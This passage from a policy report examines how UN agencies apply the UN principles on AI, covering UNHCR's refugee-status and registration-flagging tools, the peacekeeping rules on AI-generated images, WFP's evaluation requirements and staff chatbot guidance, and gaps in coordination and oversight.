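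The guidelines for buying AI, which were already being prepared in July 2022, are the most important unresolved item. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, a summary of the group's work, mentions the principles, the white paper and an online catalogue of AI initiatives, but no procurement guidelines. A version may have circulated internally, but suppliers and the public cannot hold an agency to guidelines they have not seen.

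The need for such guidelines had grown by 2024. In Bern, HLCM members worried that dependence on large technology companies would raise costs and bring restrictive contract terms, which could limit the UN's flexibility and impartiality. They suggested negotiating together. Joint negotiation could also help agencies meet their ethical duties, because a company that ignores one small agency's request for test results or audit rights may respond when thirty organizations ask for the same clause. HLCM's Procurement Network was a natural place to draft such a clause, but it closed in 2025 after 38 sessions, and a new Supply Chain Network took over its work (UN Chief Executives Board, 2025).

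### Who coordinates now

HLCM's task force disbanded once the committee adopted the framework. Further work was to go to existing bodies, including a group on generative AI within the Digital and Technology Network, which brings together UN technology officials.

HLCP met in Madrid a few days later and extended the inter-agency working group for only 12 months, partly because governments had just agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a new UN office to coordinate digital matters. Committee members also wanted the group to concentrate on coherent policy and leave operational questions to other forums, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). Within one week, the UN system had closed the body that wrote the model policy and steered the body that wrote the principles away from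 operations. Neither committee specifically assigned anyone to follow up on agency policies.

At its October 2025 meeting in Vienna, HLCP ended the working group's mandate as one of its temporary bodies, and members strongly supported turning the group into an independent mechanism outside the committee. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's report of the meeting, the group's leaders had not yet consulted its members on new terms of reference at the time. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes a group of more than 50 entities that has become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat.

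The change makes the group's future more secure, but the group may shift its attention further towards governments. Its leaders said the new arrangements would better support member states' mandates, and the General Assembly has asked the Secretary-General to draw on the group to support a new scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. This work is worthwhile, but it doesn't include checking how UN agencies use their own software.

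### Independent oversight

The JIU would be well placed to do that checking. It is the only independent external oversight body that works across the UN system, and it has 28 participating organizations. None of the six reports it issued in 2025 was about AI, and none of the six new reviews in its 2026 programme is devoted to it. Three reviews on its 2026 workplan cover related subjects. One, on digital transformation, mentions the responsible use of AI but aims mainly to compare organizations' efforts and identify good practices. Another, carried over from 2025, covers data governance. The third examines how organizations divide responsibility for managing and auditing risks, which could show whether the structures that the model policy framework relies on work.

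Even a dedicated JIU review would leave out some large users of AI. The World Bank, which has the longest entry in ITU's report at 54 pages, is not one of the JIU's participating organizations. Neither is IFAD, which helped lead the task force. IOM, whose official helped present the framework in Bern, will join in January 2027.

The JIU cannot force an organization to accept its recommendations, but it publishes what organizations do with them. Organizations reported implementing 64% of the recommendations it issued between 2017 and 2024. HLCM has not asked for a comparable figure on the model policy framework, so no similar record shows which agencies ignore it.

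## How UN organizations have applied the principles

There is no common record of agency policies, so the best guide to how organizations have used the principles is what each has published about its own AI. WFP requires its evaluation work to follow the principles. UNHCR and the Department of Peace Operations cite them among several influences, and the UN Secretariat's 2025 guidance for staff leaves them out.

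### Refugee interviews and status decisions

UNHCR's plans for AI deserve a close look because in some countries the agency itself decides who is a refugee. UNHCR published them in August 2025 in its *AI Approach* (UNHCR, 2025). The document is partly a policy and partly an appeal to companies, foundations and governments to fund the projects.

UNHCR is developing a tool to find out why procedures for refugee status determination are slow and vary. In these procedures, staff interview an asylum seeker and decide whether the person qualifies for protection. The tool uses process mining, which reconstructs the path of each case from computer records, and machine learning to identify what delays interviews, transcripts, assessments and reviews. For example, a manager might learn that cases in one language are waiting for an interpreter, and hire another. UNHCR states that the tool is not intended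 to automate decisions on eligibility.

That limit fits the rule against leaving decisions on fundamental rights to AI, although UNHCR does not cite the rule as its reason. The tool could still affect decisions indirectly. If it showed that long interviews cause delays, managers might press staff to shorten them, which would harm applicants who need time to describe torture.

Automatic transcription could affect UNHCR's decisions on refugee status. The agency conducts 25,000 status interviews a year, lasting three hours on average, and estimates that software could save up to 25,000 hours, or one hour per interview. In Iraq it is building a language model to transcribe Sorani Kurdish, a language with little training data. A caseworker may rely on the transcript to judge whether an account is consistent, so an error such as writing 2015 instead of 2005 could make an applicant seem to contradict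 herself. UNHCR calls accurate records a key safeguard for fair decisions and acknowledges difficulties with interpretation, recording equipment and sound quality. It gives no error rate and does not mention letting applicants check the transcript.

In its shorter public summary, UNHCR lists status determination and transcription among the purposes for which it "is deploying" AI tools, but the full document describes the status determination tool as unfinished.

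### How many flags would be wrong?

UNHCR uses AI to look for anomalies in registration, aid and resettlement data. The agency interviews and registers about 100,000 refugees a month, and it wants to find duplicate records and people who misrepresent their situation. This aim is legitimate because fraud takes aid from others.

UNHCR has not published the tool's error rates, but a hypothetical example shows how most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 records contain a misrepresentation, and that the tool flags 90% of those and 2% of the accurate records. It would correctly flag 900 records, miss 100, and wrongly flag 1,980 of the 99,000 accurate ones. Only 31% of its 2,880 flags would be correct.

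The tool catches 90% of misrepresentations, but the chance that a flag is right is much lower than 90%, which a caseworker might not realize. Accurate records outnumber misrepresented ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. If 5% of records were misrepresented, the same tool would raise 4,500 correct flags and 1,900 wrong ones, so 70% of its flags would be correct. To judge the tool, UNHCR therefore has to know how common misrepresentation is among the people it registers, as well as the tool's technical accuracy.

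If each flag takes half an hour to check, checking 2,880 flags takes 1,440 hours a month, roughly the working time of nine or ten people. An agency without that many staff would have to leave families waiting or let staff confirm flags without properly checking them.

The table sets out the principles that such a tool engages and the safeguards that UNHCR describes for its AI systems in general.

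| Principle | Issue for registration data | Safeguard UNHCR states |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the fraud found justifies the wrong flags | Risk and AI impact assessments at the planning stage |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Whether the tool flags some groups more often | Measures against bias in data preparation and training |
| Human autonomy and oversight | Whether staff have the time and authority to dismiss a flag | Human oversight and a "human-in-command" approach |
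| Transparency and explainability | Whether refugees learn that software flagged them, and why | Explainable inputs and outputs; no specific duty to tell the refugee |
| Responsibility and accountability | Whether someone corrects a wrong flag | Monitoring and feedback; no appeal procedure for flags |

These are the right safeguards, but UNHCR does not explain how they work for this tool, including whether a family keeps its aid while staff check a flag. Most wrong flags do little harm if aid continues during the check, but nearly 2,000 a month would be a serious harm if it stops.

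UNHCR also needs to explain more fully why the tool is necessary. It writes that its interviews already "provide reasonable safeguards" and that AI would add to them. To justify the tool, the agency would have to estimate how much misrepresentation the interviews miss and how much of that the tool finds.

### Who can stop a UNHCR project?

UNHCR cites the UN principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and a 2024 UN policy on human rights due diligence as frameworks that its guidelines build on. A footnote mistakenly lists eleven UN principles instead of ten because it separates privacy from data protection, but the substance is unchanged.

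UNHCR adds five principles of its own. AI should be ethical and based on human rights, responsible by design, and centred on people. UNHCR should also have robust internal governance and meaningful partnerships. Responsibility by design is the most concrete principle, as it includes impact assessments and measures against bias. Under the people-centred principle, UNHCR promises that refugees will help to design AI projects. The partnership principle includes a two-stage check on companies before UNHCR works with them.

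UNHCR does not name anyone who must reject an AI system if its impact assessment goes badly, so it is hard to tell who could stop a project. A Transformation Governance Board oversees digital projects, a High-level AI Working Group gives strategic direction, and a group of managers and technical experts serves as a forum for discussion. An Architecture Review Board examines AI systems for security, scalability and compatibility with other systems, but not for fairness to refugees. UNHCR also has a mandatory risk review, in which offices can add AI risks to a register. In August 2025, it was still setting up a new coordination function.

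### A withdrawn video and new rules for peacekeepers

The Guardian article *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025) reported that aid organizations were using AI-generated pictures of vulnerable people, partly because of concerns over consent and cost. According to DESIblitz, the UN had also posted a YouTube video with AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict, including the testimony of a Burundian woman who described how three men raped her in 1993.

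PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reported that the UN removed the video after The Guardian contacted it. A spokesperson for UN Peacekeeping replied that the video was more than a year old, showed "improper use of AI" and might pose risks to information integrity. By then, the principles had stated for three years that AI systems should not deceive people. But that statement is too general to give a video editor much help in deciding when a re-enactment becomes deceptive.

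The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) took effect on 1 June 2026. It sets out a detailed procedure that is mandatory for everyone in peacekeeping who produces, approves or distributes such content, including soldiers, interns and outside suppliers. It does not mention the withdrawn video, so it is unclear whether the video prompted it.

The procedure has three categories:

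- **Photorealistic material**, which people could reasonably mistake for a real recording. The department prohibits it, with an exception for training. Staff may not repost it in their official capacity either.
- **Non-realistic material**, such as cartoons, symbolic images and robotic voices. Staff may use it with a clear label, and under further conditions if the subject is sensitive.
- **Technical editing**, such as colour correction or noise reduction. Staff may use AI for this if the result does not mislead anyone.

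Whatever technique produced the material, staff have to ask whether someone in a country that hosts peacekeepers could mistake it for a real recording. If they are unsure, they should not use it. This standard is sensible because a press officer in New York may recognize an artificial image that a villager with little experience of AI would believe.

On subjects such as violence and displacement, staff should use real pictures unless these would put someone at risk. In that case, they may use non-realistic AI images, but must remove identifying details and consult experts. The images may explain a subject, but may not represent lived experience or serve as legal testimony. Even a cartoon version of the Burundian woman's account would probably break this rule, because it would represent her lived experience.

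The training exception allows photorealistic images and AI-generated voices in virtual reality and other simulations. Only UN peacekeeping trainers may make and use the material, and they must keep it labeled. They may not share it outside the UN, even with member states. This is a significant limit because these governments supply the troops and are responsible for much of their training.

The exception also conflicts with another part of the procedure, under which photorealistic AI images must "never" depict violence or human suffering. Under the workflow in the annex, a trainer's simulation of an attack on a village would be "PROHIBITED", even though peacekeepers need to practise for such attacks. The department probably did not intend this and can correct the text in the review due by June 2027.

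Staff need permission before they make photorealistic training material or non-realistic images on sensitive subjects. At headquarters they apply to the head of the department, who takes advice from its information integrity and communications staff. In the field they apply to the head of mission, with advice from communications and human rights staff where the mission has them. Applicants must cover four points:

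- the risks to human rights or the UN's reputation;
- whether and why artificial material is necessary and proportionate to the risks, including why real images may not be an option;
- the measures that will reduce the risks;
- who is responsible for the content, and how the office will put mistakes right.

For sensitive subjects, the head of the department or mission must also approve the finished product. An applicant whose only reason for using AI is that it costs less than a photographer would struggle to satisfy the second point.

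This test closely resembles the UN principle of defined purpose, necessity and proportionality, but the UN Department of Peace Operations does not name the principle as its source. The department describes the whole procedure as "informed by" the UN principles and several other texts, including the Global Digital Compact and guidance on human rights due diligence. Human rights lawyers had also used such tests long before 2022. The principles may have contributed to the department's test, but they should not be credited as its origin.

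Staff who break the rules may face corrective measures or extra training. The "Monitoring and Compliance" section does not require anyone to count applications, refusals or violations. The procedure excludes AI for data analysis, so it would not cover software that predicts where armed groups will attack.

### WFP's evaluations and its other AI systems

WFP makes the firmest use of the principles, but only for evaluations, which examine whether its programmes work. It draws on a text from the UN Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of evaluation offices, which approved it as a reference document at its 2025 annual meeting (UNEG, 2025). The working group behind the text has more than 53 members from 21 agencies and is co-chaired by UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund (UNEG, *Data Analytics and AI Working Group*).

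WFP (2025) explains that UNEG built on the UN principles when it wrote five of its own for evaluators. Evaluators should be open about and accountable for their use of AI, treat people fairly and include them, protect personal data, ensure results are valid and reliable, and respect human rights. The principle on valid and reliable results has no direct counterpart among the ten UN principles. Evaluators need it because an AI summary that misreports interviews could lead WFP to continue a programme that isn't working.

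Under WFP's brief of September 2025, evaluation teams must comply with both sets of principles. Managers must include standard paragraphs on AI in the terms of reference for each evaluation, so the duties also apply to the outside firms WFP hires. A team needs written approval from WFP's Office of Evaluation before it uses AI, and must then disclose the purpose and scope of that use in its first report. People must review AI analyses before the team treats them as evidence. The team must also document its methods and checks, and give WFP the records on request.

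These specific duties will probably have more effect than the general requirement to follow the principles. An official can easily check whether a team had written approval, but would struggle to tell whether its use of a chatbot promoted environmental sustainability. WFP allows for this difficulty by requiring teams to apply the principles only as far as they are relevant and applicable.

Outside its evaluation work, WFP had much less in place when it wrote its AI strategy for 2025 to 2027. WFP states in the strategy that it has adopted the UN principles, which it calls UNESCO's, and reprints all ten. It also acknowledges that its AI governance and risk framework "has not yet been established" and that it does not yet have specialized teams for validation, risk management and compliance.

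The same strategy lists 21 existing AI initiatives, including HungerMap Live, which forecasts food security up to 60 days ahead; SKAI and DEEP, which assess damage to buildings from satellite and drone images; and NEMO, which helps to collect complaints from hotlines and monitor their quality. An early governance committee and interim guidance for employees provided some supervision of these systems. But although WFP had already endorsed the principles, it did not yet have the independent validation teams that are supposed to test models for accuracy and fairness before deployment. To its credit, WFP admitted this publicly.

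### Chatbots and other office tools

*Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* is a message sent to Secretariat staff on 5 March 2025 by Bernardo Mariano Junior, the technology chief who had helped lead the HLCM task force. He authorized Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the only free chatbot for daily work. Staff may enter confidential data but not strictly confidential data, and unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information may count as misconduct. Staff must verify the chatbot's output and remain accountable for its quality and accuracy.

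Mariano refers staff to the Global Digital Compact and General Assembly resolutions, among other texts, but not to the ten principles. This is surprising, since his own office led their drafting with UNESCO. He may have thought, reasonably, that people using a chatbot need instructions more than principles. But the accountability principle also calls for organizations to have oversight and audit mechanisms, which individual users can't supply.

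WHO issued workplace guidance on AI in 2025. Pujari (2026) announced the second version in *Responsible AI @ WHO* in January 2026, explaining that staff were increasingly using unvetted public AI tools, which could expose WHO's data. Pujari's summary does not mention the UN principles.

WHO teaches through paired examples of how staff may and may not use AI. Staff may draft internal reports with an approved tool, but may not rely solely on AI-generated content without human oversight (Pujari, 2026). They may use AI-generated animations and avatars, but not realistic AI images or videos of people, places or situations, for internal or external use (Pujari, 2026). Employees can apply such examples immediately, which is hard to do with a principle on human autonomy.

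### Where the cases agree and differ

| Organization and text | Link to the UN principles | Main requirement | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR, AI Approach | Cited as a framework to build on | Impact assessments and human oversight | Several boards; nobody named as responsible for refusing a system |
| Department of Peace Operations, procedure | "Informed by" them | No photorealistic AI material except for training | Head of department or mission, for training and sensitive material |
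| WFP, evaluation brief | Conformity required | Disclosure and human validation | Office of Evaluation |
| WFP, AI strategy | All ten adopted | Governance framework still to be written | A technology committee oversees AI |
| Secretariat, staff guidance | None | One free chatbot; limits on data | Technology office authorizes the tools |
| WHO, workplace guidance | None in the public summary | Approved tools and human checks | Not stated in the public summary |

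The organizations agree that people must oversee AI and remain responsible for the results. Most also restrict the data that staff may give to AI tools, and several require labels or disclosure when AI is used.

UN organizations differ on details that the principles leave open. WHO's example on realistic images has no exception for training, while peacekeeping trainers have one. WFP uses AI-generated avatars to give security briefings. Peacekeeping staff would need permission to use such an avatar if viewers could mistake it for a real person, and could use it only in training.

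The rules are clearest where AI affects people's rights least. A press officer in a peacekeeping mission can look up who must approve an AI image of a displaced family, but a displaced family cannot find out from UNHCR's document who will review the flag on its registration. Images and chatbots are admittedly easier to regulate, because a supervisor can look at a picture or ban a website, while errors in a registration tool show up only when someone tests it on many records.

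Public evidence of compliance is scarce in every case. UNHCR, WFP and the Department of Peace Operations published these texts without audit results, completed impact assessments or figures on complaints. Outsiders have the best chance of checking compliance in WFP's evaluations, because each report should disclose the use of AI where appropriate. A journalist checked the withdrawn video, the only one of these cases in which outside criticism led to a public correction.
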